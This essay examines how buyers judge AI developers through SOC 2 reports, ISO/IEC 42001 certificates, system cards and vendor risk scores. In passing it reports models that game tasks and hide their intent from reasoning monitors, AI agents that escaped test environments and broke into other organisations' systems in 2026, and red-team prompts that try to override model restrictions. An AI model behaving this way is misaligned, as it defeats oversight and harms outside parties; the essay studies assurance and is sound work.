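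The main check on the auditors is peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work, normally every three years. A buyer may have relied on two or three annual reports before a review takes place. Buyers can look up an audit firm's record themselves, but few are likely to do so if they do not open the SOC 2 report. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, collected 24,041 peer review records for the compliance platform Secureframe and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits.

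### The accountants' response

In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers how to look for copied audits. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a reviewer who finds warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, should compare several of a firm's SOC 2 files, often about five, from different partners. If the firm has used identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, the audits do not meet professional standards. AICPA staff also planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews of SOC 2 firms on 1 June.

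Comparing five files is a good way to detect copying by a firm that copies most of its reports. Five randomly chosen reports will include at least two copies about 99% of the time if four fifths of the firm's reports come from one template, but only about 26% of the time if one fifth do. Unlike Gujarat's backchecks, a peer review covers the auditor's files and not the client's systems, so a false report with original wording could pass.

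An audit firm that fails may have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its finished audits. Journal of Accountancy's list of follow-up actions does not include warning buyers who hold the firm's reports. The AICPA is also considering a SOC Quality Center, which could give participating firms a quality badge. Buyers could then check that the auditor has a badge and the vendor has a report without reading the report.

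### Two clean reports on different AI controls

A SOC 2 report can cover five subjects, none of them specific to AI, and companies choose their own controls, so two AI companies can get clean reports for rather different work. Suppose that both sell a chatbot to hospitals. Company A lists controls for staff passwords, encryption and backups. Company B lists the same controls and two more: it limits who can copy the model's weights, and it regularly tests whether instructions hidden in a document could make the chatbot reveal patient records. If both companies' controls pass, both receive a clean opinion on security, and a buyer who asks only whether a report exists will treat them as equal.

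Company B may even look worse to a buyer who skims the report, because its auditor has more controls to test. The auditor might find that B missed one of its monthly tests for hidden instructions and record an exception. Company A's report would not have that exception because A doesn't have the control. Until buyers compare the lists of controls, an AI company has some reason to leave out the ones it might fail.

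An AICPA working group has been preparing educational material for people who use SOC 2 reports and assessing whether the reports meet their needs, according to the Journal of Accountancy's February article. The material could teach buyers to compare the lists of controls, but each audited company would still choose and pay its own auditor.

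## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and what AI developers show customers

A SOC 2 report does not have to cover AI, so a buyer who wants an AI-specific document may ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. This standard, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control how it develops, sells or uses AI. Both a company that trains models and a bank that only uses a chatbot can apply for a certificate.

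### What the standard requires

Sensiba's *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?* lists seven clauses with substantive requirements: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. In practice they form a cycle. For example, a company selling a chatbot to hospitals would write an AI policy and decide which products its management system covers. Its staff would list risks, such as wrong advice about doses, and choose controls to reduce them. They would also assess how the chatbot could affect patients and society. Once the chatbot was in use, the company would monitor it, audit its own procedures, have senior managers review the results and correct any problems.

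An annex to the standard lists possible controls. The company records which ones it uses in a document called a statement of applicability, and must justify leaving any out.

The impact assessment makes the standard broader than SOC 2, because it covers harm to people who are not customers. But the company carries out the assessment and picks the controls itself. Google Cloud acknowledges on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page that the standard mandates no specific AI controls. Manimbo (2026) writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* that the standard does not regulate what AI systems produce or require particular technical methods. Manimbo works for Schellman, which sells these certificates and has little reason to understate what they cover. ISO (2023) likewise describes the standard as a way to manage AI across an organisation, not to examine the details of specific applications.

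Suppose the chatbot company decides to release a new version only if it answers at least 90% of questions about doses correctly. An auditor can check that staff ran the test and that a named manager approved the result. If the version scored 85% and the company released it anyway, the auditor should record a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement). The auditor might also ask whether a 10% error rate fits the company's own assessment of the danger to patients. But the standard sets no pass mark, and a competitor that required 99% would get the same certificate. The certificate shows that the auditor found the company following its process, not that a model passed a test.

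### From the standard to the certificate

ISO sells the 51-page standard for 225 Swiss francs but does not certify anyone. A developer chooses a certification body and pays it for the audit. The certification body may also pay an accreditation body to examine and approve it. Schellman took eight months to become the first certifier approved for this standard by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditation body, according to Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*.

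ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for certifiers of management systems. ISO (2025) added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra rules for those that certify AI management systems. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) checks applicants against both. Its checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), reproduces many of the requirements.

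Several rules for certifiers deal with conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. The people who audit a client cannot decide whether it gets the certificate. Certifiers must examine whether their sources of income put pressure on their impartiality, but the client still chooses the certifier and pays the fee.

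BSI (2025), a large certification body, offers a "voluntary and advisory" assessment before the formal audit. The rules let a certifier check whether a client is ready but forbid it to recommend specific solutions, so whether this assessment complies depends on what BSI tells the client. BSI's brochure also says that a certificate signals adherence to "the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use", which an audit of management processes cannot establish.

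The audit has two stages. Auditors first read the company's documents, then use interviews, observation and records to check whether it follows its own policies. Ordinary audits are scheduled, as they were in Gujarat, and the certifier agrees on the dates with the client in advance. The certifier may also visit unannounced, for instance after a complaint. The client may object to an auditor if it has a valid reason. A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the years between. These audits can be narrower than the original one.

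Auditors look at samples, so they can miss a failure even if they work honestly. If a company skipped its impact assessment for 3 of 30 releases and the auditor examined 5 releases at random, the auditor would have a 57% chance of missing all three. Audit reports must carry a disclaimer about sampling. EY CertifyPoint (2026) included a broader disclaimer on the certificate it issued for Google Cloud's quality management under a different ISO standard, stating that the certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance" on the company's performance.

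AI developers may also want to withhold source code or data from the auditors. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the client must declare such limits before the audit, and the certifier decides whether it can do the work without the missing material. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the client grants access. The certifier cannot compel disclosure, and it may lose its fee if it refuses to proceed.

A certifier must also have insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This covers damage resulting from breaches of the management standard, which the NABCB checklist distinguishes from product liability. A certifier would not have to pay merely because a client's model caused harm.

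### Which developers hold a certificate

Four of the largest sellers of AI models and services advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anthropic lists its certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and covers its consumer plans in a separate article. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also records the certificate, but not its scope or certifier. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced Google's certificate. Google now lists its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app as certified.

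AWS, Amazon's cloud business, used Schellman for its ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Microsoft used Mastermind, a certification body approved by the International Accreditation Service, for its 365 Copilot assistant, and then again for Security Copilot and the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry.

| Company | Products named | Certifier named | Where customers can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commercial products | Not in its list of credentials | Copies on request through its trust portal |
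| AWS | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract, Transcribe | Schellman | The certificate lists the services covered |
| Google | Cloud Platform, Workspace, Gemini app | Not on its certification page | A public database of accredited certificates |
| Microsoft | 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, Azure AI Foundry Models, Security Copilot | Mastermind | Certificate and audit report on its Service Trust Portal |
| OpenAI | None listed | None | None |

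OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists which audits cover which products as of 28 July. It includes SOC 2 and the ISO standards for information security and privacy, but not ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI could hold an unadvertised ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, though companies usually publicize them.

The AWS certificate shows why scope matters. It covered four services when AWS announced it in November 2024. Bedrock lets customers use models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. Q Business answers questions from a company's own files, Textract extracts text from documents, and Transcribe turns speech into text. The announcement did not include Rekognition, which analyses faces. It also didn't name the offices involved, although a certificate has to identify the sites it covers.

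A hospital that uses Claude through Bedrock can treat AWS's certificate as evidence about how AWS runs Bedrock. AWS's risk assessment has to include the outside services that Bedrock depends on, but an audit of AWS does not examine how Anthropic trained Claude or decided it was safe to release. Anthropic's own certificate might cover those activities, depending on its scope. The hospital would need to read both certificates and their statements of applicability to know which controls the auditors examined.

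Reported audits have found no problems. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that Copilot's 2026 recertification produced no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement, for the second audit in a row. Large companies with experienced compliance departments may well run their systems properly. The standard may also be easy for such companies to meet, or the auditors may not have looked very hard. Accountants at AAFCPAs are wary of SOC 2 reports without exceptions for this reason. A buyer cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing how often other applicants fail.

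### OpenAI's trust portal and its system cards

If corporate customers have pushed developers to disclose how safe their models are, those disclosures should appear where developers send these customers, such as OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. Anyone can view OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate for information security there. Customers who log in can also get the latest SOC 2 report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, and documents about the security of card payments. OpenAI describes the portal as a source of answers about security and privacy, and nearly everything in it is about those two subjects.

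The portal's list of updates has one item on AI safety research, a link to an OpenAI study of models that exploit loopholes in their tasks. The researchers found that a second model could detect much of this by reading the first model's written reasoning. When they penalised the suspicious reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model's written reasoning no longer showed its intentions. The finding is important, but customers cannot learn from it how often the product on sale behaves this way.

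OpenAI publishes that kind of information in its system cards, the testing reports that accompany major models. Its card for GPT-5, from August 2025, gives results for dangerous requests, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, false statements and deception. OpenAI also explains in the card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could and applied extra safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. This decision followed the company's Preparedness Framework, a public policy on severe risks. The 2025 version sets capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and describes the safeguards that each threshold requires.

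The two sets of documents overlap little. A hospital could learn from the SOC 2 report whether OpenAI promptly removes departing staff's access, and from the system card how often a model complies with dangerous requests. The main overlap is security, since the Preparedness Framework also calls for protecting powerful models from theft.

The security documents also get more formal checks. Outsiders sign the main ones, whereas OpenAI writes its own system cards and decides what goes into them. Outside groups test some models before release, and the GPT-5 card includes findings from the evaluation organisation METR, but these groups do not give an opinion on the card as a whole. Customers therefore get independent assurance mainly about their own data and must rely more on the developer's word about risks to the public.

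This evidence suggests that customers' procurement requirements have led OpenAI to prepare separate security and privacy documents, while customers get safety information from documents that OpenAI publishes for everyone. A large customer may obtain more under a confidentiality agreement, but the portal is a fair guide to what OpenAI expects most customers to request. A hospital worried about AI agents like those that escaped OpenAI's test environment in 2026 would have to request information beyond what the portal offers.

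In an account of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic cites its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in support of several public pledges, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Those commitments concern severe risks from the most capable models. A certified management system may help a company keep them, but readers would need to know the certificate's scope and the controls it covers to tell whether the auditors examined the company's work on those risks.

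### Governments as buyers

Governments can demand documents that a hospital group could not obtain on its own, though much of what they ask for also concerns security. OpenAI's compliance list includes versions of ChatGPT and the company's programming interface that meet FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, and TX-RAMP, its Texan equivalent. Claude received TX-RAMP certification in April (TX-RAMP, 2026). The accompanying service description explains where Anthropic processes data, how it separates customers from one another and whether it trains models on what they type, and it refers to Anthropic's SOC 2 assessment. If other approvals rely on an audit, weaknesses in it could do more damage than its readers realise.

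The federal government has begun to ask about the models too. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-22, which set purchasing rules on matters such as competition between vendors and the use of government data for training. OMB's memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, is more specific about documents. It carries out an executive order requiring language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures.

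Under M-26-04, an agency buying a language model should obtain at least four things:

- the vendor's acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

An agency can also ask how the developer trained the model, how the model scored on evaluations and whether a reseller has modified it. The system card, which was largely missing from OpenAI's portal, therefore becomes part of the purchasing file. The agency reads the evidence itself and doesn't need a paid rater's summary.

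The memorandum may not produce much new safety information, however. Leading developers already publish system cards, and the government wants them in order to judge accuracy and political neutrality. A card could satisfy an agency on both while giving few details about biological misuse. The memorandum also does not require an independent auditor to verify the card. Its main advantage over a certificate is that vendors can face a financial penalty. The executive order tells agencies to write contracts that make a vendor pay for its model's removal if it breaks the principles and does not fix the problem. If the government attached similar terms to safety tests, vendors would have a financial reason to report the results accurately.

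### TRUSTe and the companies that apply

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, so a certificate's value depends partly on who applies. If the audit is easy and careless developers are the most eager to apply, a certificate can become a sign of carelessness. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and the best-documented case is TRUSTe's privacy seals for websites.

In 2006, Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compared sites certified by TRUSTe with uncertified ones, using an internet provider's list of more than 500,000 popular sites. To judge the sites independently of TRUSTe, it used data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for hazards such as spam and unwanted software. By that measure, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Edelman disclosed being on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

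Sites that seek a seal may be larger or more commercial than average, and so have more opportunities to misbehave. Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, therefore repeated the comparison using only complex commercial sites, and the difference remained. Edelman also found that BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better. This suggests that the problem was weak entry requirements rather than voluntary certification itself.

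TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures are compatible with Edelman's. If 80 of 1,000 applicants were untrustworthy, and TRUSTe turned away 32 of those 80 and 88 of the other 920, it would reject 12% overall, and about 5.5% of the sites it certified would still be untrustworthy. Certified sites would be more trustworthy than applicants as a group, but the applicants were so much worse than the rest of the web that a site with a seal would still be less likely to be trustworthy than one without.

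A better objection is that the two organisations measured different things. TRUSTe reviewed how sites handled personal information, and a site could honour its privacy policy while distributing unwanted software. Some of the sites Edelman counted as untrustworthy may therefore have deserved their seals by TRUSTe's criteria. Visitors who took the seal as a general sign of safety would still have been misled. A customer who reads an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that a model is safe makes a similar mistake.

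TRUSTe also failed to do some of the checks it had promised. In a complaint announced in November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of certified companies between 2006 and January 2013 and had misrepresented itself as a nonprofit. TRUSTe said it had carried out most of its annual reviews, and settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved in March, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

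### What accreditation adds

An accredited certifier would find it harder to skip as many reviews as TRUSTe did. It must keep records of its surveillance audits, which the accreditation body can inspect. An accreditation body that read TRUSTe's files would have had a good chance of noticing hundreds of missing reviews well before 2013. A client that refuses surveillance audits should have its certificate suspended, and buyers can check whether a certificate is still valid, for example in Schellman's client directory.

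Accreditation does less to reduce adverse selection. Accreditation bodies such as NABCB and ANAB can check that a certifier applies ISO/IEC 42001 properly, but they can't add a pass mark that the standard lacks. They also depend on fees from the certifiers they supervise, and a certifier can choose among several bodies. Schellman and Mastermind, for instance, got their accreditation from different ones. A certifier that expects strict treatment from one body might therefore apply to another.

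The companies that advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certificates so far are large businesses with reputations to protect, and they sell to corporate customers who ask for such certificates. In this they do not look like TRUSTe's weaker clients. AWS, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all have a certificate, so it is of limited help to a buyer choosing between them. OpenAI appears not to have one, but that is weak evidence about its safety, because it submits to other audits and publishes its own test results.

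Edelman could expose the problem with TRUSTe's seals only because SiteAdvisor had tested the same websites for its own purposes. Even if a similar record of harm existed for AI companies, there would be too few leading developers for a reliable comparison. The many smaller vendors that build products on those developers' models would make a better sample, if someone recorded their failures.

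## Scores sold to corporate buyers

Few buyers have time to compare developers' certificates control by control, so some look up a score on a vendor risk platform instead. Some of these platforms now cover AI developers as well as other suppliers, and some newer raters grade only AI companies or models.

### From answers and scans to a score

Many platforms start with a shared questionnaire like those in the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)'s public registry. OpenAI's answers have been in that registry since April 2024. CSA has one form for cloud services and another for AI, according to its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* page. The AI form asks about the controls in CSA's AI Controls Matrix, which has 243 objectives in 18 security domains.

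Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025) describes Valid-AI-ted, a CSA service that uses AI to grade each of a supplier's answers and sends the results privately to the supplier. CSA members can revise their answers and resubmit as often as they like, and others can do so up to ten times. A supplier that passes gets a badge, but buyers cannot tell from it how many attempts the supplier made. Some suppliers will use the feedback to fix real gaps, while others may only improve their wording. If a weak supplier had a 20% chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, it would have an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

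Other platforms scan suppliers from outside, looking for weaknesses in systems that anyone can reach over the internet, such as a server running old software. These scans do not require the supplier's cooperation, so the supplier cannot block a bad result as easily as a CDO seller could. But an outside scan cannot show who inside an AI developer can copy a model's weights, or what the developer found when it tested the model.

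Software can also read a supplier's policies and audit reports and pick out the passages that answer a buyer's questions. This saves time, but the answers are reliable only if the documents are true. If an auditor signed a report without testing anything, as Delve's critics allege, the software would copy the false result into the score.

The platform then weights and combines the evidence. 3PRM's *The Problem with Black-Box Scoring* describes a score with three components, 75% of which comes by default from the supplier's own questionnaire answers. A supplier with perfect answers would score at least 75 out of 100 even if it got zero on the other two components. ProcessUnity's *How to Use and Interpret Risk Index* describes a blend of suppliers' answers, outside data and predictions, which suppliers can update in real time. ProcessUnity presents this as an advantage over older ratings that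 "don't let you influence your score". Letting suppliers influence their scores helps those that have just fixed a fault, but also those that give false answers.

### Platforms with customers on both sides

Vendor scores are mainly for buyers, but some platforms also serve the companies they score. ProcessUnity advertises its index as useful to both buyers and vendors. UpGuard (2026) scans vendors for buyers and also runs trust centres and security profiles for companies that want to show their security to customers. Such a platform has less reason to inflate a vendor's score than a credit rating agency has to inflate an issuer's, because the vendor isn't buying the score. Still, a vendor that dislikes its score could move its other business to a competitor.

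Free scores often advertise a paid product or service. Kovrr's *Instantly Assess Third-Party AI Risk for Free* lets visitors look up AI vendors and directs them to Kovrr's risk management platform. EFROS, which sells AI governance work to buyers, publishes a free index of 20 AI vendors. In *How the US AI Vendor Governance Index is built*, EFROS promises never to take a vendor's money for including it or raising its score. That removes the usual reason for leniency. But a company that sells help with governance gaps has some reason to find them, so payment by buyers doesn't guarantee neutrality either.

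### RiskRubric's report cards

RiskRubric is one of the few free commercial-style ratings based on attacking the AI model itself. CSA and Noma Security launched it in September 2025 with two other security companies, Harmonic Security and Haize Labs. Their announcement, *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard* (2025), promised assessments of hundreds of language models. The grades originally covered six subjects, or pillars. CSA announced a second version in June 2026 that replaces one pillar and changes the weights of the others.

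| Pillar | What RiskRubric examines | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Published data sources, training details and licence terms | 15% | 16% |
| Reliability | How much the model's answers vary when a test is repeated | 20% | 16% |
| Security | Resistance to prompts that bypass safeguards or carry hostile code | 25% | 20% |
| Privacy | Requests for personal data and leaks of training data | 20% | 16% |
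| Safety | Filters against harmful content | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | The model's history and improvement over time | 5% | None |
| Excessive agency | Whether the system stays within its permitted scope | None | 16% |

Sima (2025), in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, reported that each model is tested with more than 1,000 reliability prompts and 200 adversarial ones. The adversarial prompts are a form of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Reavis (2025), in *RiskRubric*, described one indicator for which software sends prompts that try to make the model ignore its restrictions or reveal hidden instructions, and keeps transcripts of the attacks that work. Another indicator compares the model's answers with trusted references to find false statements.

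RiskRubric bases its transparency score on public sources such as the model card, in which a developer describes a model and its training. Each pillar gets a score from 0 to 100. A weighted formula combines the scores into a total, which becomes a grade from A to F.

In September 2025 the totals ranged from 47 to 94 with a median of 81, according to Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025). Just over half of the models earned an A or a B. Hugging Face suggested that buyers could require a minimum total, such as 75, before approving a model.

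A model can reach the minimum total score while failing one pillar completely. If the total is the weighted average, a model that scored zero on safety and 90 on the other five pillars would pass with 76.5 under the version 1 weights and 75.6 under the new ones. Buyers can avoid this by setting a minimum for each pillar, which the report cards make possible. Reavis describes a security team doing something similar when it checks whether a model meets its thresholds for reliability and privacy.

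Hugging Face also found that models with strong security scores almost always did better on safety, and inferred that better security reduces harmful output. Part of the correlation may come from the tests themselves, because both pillars use adversarial prompts and a model that has learned to refuse suspicious requests will do well on both. The safety pillar measures how well the filters work, but not how much the model could help someone make a weapon if they failed, or how well the developer would contain the model.

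### What version 2 adds

Companies increasingly use AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and connect them to other software through programs called MCP servers. An agent with too much access can do damage even if the model it is built on is safe. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) therefore announced that version 2 of RiskRubric would rate agents and MCP servers as well as models. CSA's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases the new scores on how harmful an attack would be, how likely it is and how often it succeeds in tests.

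The new excessive agency pillar covers whether an AI system exceeds its permissions, which matters to the public as well as the customer. It replaces the reputation pillar, which Catteddu says confused a vendor's track record with a model's behaviour. Separating the two makes sense in a rating of models, but version 2 has no pillar for the developer's past behaviour, so buyers need another source for that.

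Version 2 will also combine results from several testing companies, each with its own testing engine, or scanner. A confidence index will depend on how many scanners contributed to a score. More scanners should catch more faults if they test differently, but if three scanners all missed the same weakness, the buyer would have more confidence in a wrong score. CSA planned to launch the new version in the third quarter of 2026, according to *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026).

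### Who runs the tests and what else they sell

Noma's software automated the tests in version 1 of RiskRubric. Noma sells products that protect companies' AI systems, so it may gain if low grades worry buyers. Haize Labs sells red-teaming tools. Its website (2025) promoted them with endorsements from staff at the security companies HackerOne and AppOmni. If a developer whose models RiskRubric grades also bought those tools, Haize Labs would have a reason to be lenient.

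CSA is a nonprofit that works closely with the companies whose models it grades. Sima, who announced RiskRubric, chaired CSA's AI Safety Initiative, which CSA launched in partnership with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (CSA, 2023). These ties do not show that any grade is wrong, and automated tests leave less room for favouritism than an analyst's opinion does. Outsiders can check the results if they can see the transcripts. At RiskRubric's launch, CSA made the grades free and promised the full test data to "enterprise users" later.

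The first scanners for version 2 come from Deloitte Italy, PointGuard AI and Tumeryk. PointGuard AI and Tumeryk also helped write the standard. Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the paper that sets out version 2, according to CIO Influence's *Tumeryk Partners with Cloud Security Alliance, Co-Authors Industry AI Risk Framework*. Tumeryk also offers RiskRubric assessments to AI developers and vendors. PointGuard AI helped define the indicators for MCP servers, has been testing more than 20,000 of them, and plans to let people submit new ones for testing.

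CSA requires scanners to keep the raw results for audit, give stable scores when they repeat a test, and disclose when they are scoring their own or an affiliate's product. Catteddu's list of these rules does not cover products made by a scanner's paying clients. If a developer paid Tumeryk for a private assessment and Tumeryk then contributed to the developer's public grade, Tumeryk would not have to disclose the payment under the listed rules. Requiring scanners to disclose when they score a paying client's product would be a small addition, and CSA could go further by assigning the scanners itself, as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors.

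### One published weighting and a missing subject

TrustAtlas, a small rater of AI vendors, publishes both its weights and its scores, so readers can see what drives the scores. Its *State of AI Vendor Risk 2026* (2026) covers 162 vendors. TrustAtlas' default weights appear below with the scores from its *OpenAI vs Anthropic* comparison, which predates the incidents of summer 2026. Lower scores mean less risk.

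| Subject | Weight | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data handling | 25% | 23 | 3 |
| Intellectual property | 20% | 17 | 9 |
| Jurisdiction | 15% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Security | 15% | 18.25 | 18.25 |
| Regulatory compliance | 10% | 30 | 30 |
| Transparency | 8% | 10 | 5 |
| Business stability | 5% | 16 | 17.5 |
| Dependence on other suppliers | 2% | Blank | Blank |
| **Total** | **100%** | **18.36** | **11.44** |

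The totals match the weights if the blanks count as zero. TrustAtlas puts both companies in its "low" risk tier. Data handling accounts for 5 of the roughly 7 points separating them, and intellectual property for another 1.6. These subjects matter to a hospital that wants to protect patient records or a publisher worried about copyright. But TrustAtlas gives no separate weight to dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so Anthropic's lower total is not evidence that its models are less dangerous to the public.

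Giving a public-safety score a weight of 20% would mean multiplying each existing total by 0.8 and adding 0.2 times the new score. The public-safety scores in this table are invented.

| Invented public-safety risk | OpenAI's new total | Anthropic's new total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 for both | 18.69 | 13.15 |
| 60 for both | 26.69 | 21.15 |
| 60 for OpenAI, 30 for Anthropic | 26.69 | 15.15 |
| 30 for OpenAI, 60 for Anthropic | 20.69 | 21.15 |

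If both developers scored 60, OpenAI would leave the low tier, because TrustAtlas already classes a total of 24.05 as moderate. But the new subject would change the ranking only if Anthropic's public-safety risk were at least 27.7 points higher than OpenAI's. A 20% weight can therefore make both developers look riskier with little effect on which one the buyer chooses.

TrustAtlas lets buyers choose their own weights, but only for the subjects it scores. Misuse is not one of them. A buyer who cares about misuse could raise the weight for transparency or security, but neither is a close substitute.

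EFROS's index assesses vendors' documents on subjects such as data contracts, SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. For a typical developer of general-purpose models, eight equally weighted subjects make up 90% of the score, and the quality of its trust centre makes up the rest. Such a developer therefore loses 11.25 points out of 100 if it has no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and no plan to get one. A bad result on a test for dangerous capabilities would not directly lower its score, because the index does not cover such tests.

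Raters can also disagree sharply because they mean different things by risk, as ESG raters do. Kovrr gave OpenAI an overall risk score of 80.56%, while TrustAtlas called it low risk. Kovrr's score included 100% for business criticality, or how much a customer depends on the product. A popular and useful product could score high on that measure without being badly run. Kovrr's other three scores average 74%, so the two raters would still disagree sharply if business criticality were excluded.

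### Can a security rating predict a breach?

Companies suffer enough data breaches that cybersecurity raters can check whether those with poor grades suffer more of them, an advantage that AI safety raters lack. SecurityScorecard's *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology* (2025) reports that companies graded F are 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as those graded A. SecurityScorecard sells the ratings and produced this figure itself.

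The size of the difference suggests that the grades contain real information. However, an earlier paper, SecurityScorecard's *Scoring Methodology* (2024), explains that machine learning adjusts the weights to make the scores correlate as closely as possible with breaches. Weights fitted to past breaches will fit those breaches well, so the fairer test is whether they also predict breaches that weren't used to set them.

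Even a score that predicts breaches well may not help a buyer much. In a hypothetical market, 5,000 companies have an A and a 1% chance of a breach each year, and 200 have an F and a 13.8% chance. About 50 A-rated companies and 28 F-rated companies would have a breach in a year, so most F-rated companies would not have one. A buyer is right to be wary of an F, but still has reason to plan for a breach at an A-rated company.

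Bitsight (2026), which sells similar ratings, also publishes how it calculates them. This lets rated companies look for mistakes, but it does not show that the ratings predict breaches. Researchers with no stake in the ratings would need to compare old scores with a list of later breaches to test that.

AI-caused disasters may be too rare to test public-safety scores in the same way. Researchers could use less serious events instead, such as agents exceeding their permissions, but only if developers noticed and reported them consistently.

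### How a vendor challenges its score

Vendors, buyers and researchers can dispute an EFROS score by emailing the score and a public source that they think should change it. EFROS promises to acknowledge the request within five business days and normally includes any correction in the next quarterly edition. It publishes the outcome, including refusals, and does not show vendors their scores before publication. Vendors therefore cannot negotiate scores in private, which makes this process stricter than Valid-AI-ted's private resubmissions.

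The weakness of the EFROS index is that its evidence rules favour what vendors write over what they do. The permitted sources are the vendor's own trust portal, contracts, model cards and similar documents, plus the cover page of an auditor's SOC report. A vendor can correct its score by publishing a better document. If a researcher discovered that a vendor ignored its own policy, the finding would be hard to use because outside investigations are not on the list. The rules do make the index easy to reproduce.

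### What happened to scores after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. These incidents were a natural test of whether commercial scores respond to a developer's conduct. The OpenAI incident was partly a matter of conduct, because the company had missed several warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported this from OpenAI's own technical account.

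There is no known public record of a commercial rater changing either developer's score because of these incidents. Some scores may have changed without the public knowing, because many raters show their results only to subscribers and few publish dated copies.

Rankiteo, a small commercial rater, came closest to a visible response to the OpenAI incident. Its *Hugging Face and OpenAI* (2026) logged the incident with a severity of 85 but did not give a new score. Rankiteo described the incident as an attack that leaked customers' data, but recorded no loss of personal information in the same entry. It also linked the incident to both Hugging Face, which the AI agents broke into, and OpenAI, which was running them. An ordinary breach record has no obvious way to show that a company's own AI was the attacker.

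Rankiteo's earlier records suggest that one incident may not change a score much. OpenAI's score fell from 643 to 640 out of 1,000 after a software vulnerability in February 2026, and from 722 to 707 after another incident. Rankiteo rates ChatGPT separately from OpenAI. In June 2026 it gave ChatGPT a "good" score of 803 and listed no incidents, so a buyer who looked up only ChatGPT could have missed the incidents at OpenAI.

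Other raters' methods made a quick response unlikely. EFROS updates its index every quarter, and it lists a new certificate or a change of ownership, but not a safety incident, among the reasons for an earlier update. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), updated on 6 August, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 98.01 for resisting common prompt attacks. That score could be accurate whatever happened in Anthropic's test environments, because it measures how well the model resists manipulation by outsiders.

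Platforms can respond quickly to problems their scans can find. UpGuard announced on 21 October 2026 that it could detect PHP2Shell, a newly disclosed flaw in the programming language PHP. Scanning a customer's or supplier's website can reveal vulnerable software, but not whether an AI developer properly isolates its tests.

TrustAtlas's scores from before the incidents illustrate the difference between the risk that a company's systems will be broken into and the risk that its AI poses to other organisations. TrustAtlas's *Hugging Face vs OpenAI* gave Hugging Face a total of 24.05, or moderate risk, and OpenAI 18.36, or low risk. Hugging Face also had the worse security score, at 31.75 against 18.25. The scores seem reasonable in hindsight as a warning about which company's systems someone might break into, though one case proves little. But a buyer would have been wrong to take OpenAI's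 low score to mean that its AI posed little danger to other organisations.

A hospital might reasonably keep using a developer's chatbot after such an incident if the hospital's own data was never at risk, so a score that measures only the customer's risk might not need to change. But if the platform calls it a trustworthiness or safety score, buyers will expect it to reflect how the developer controls its models.

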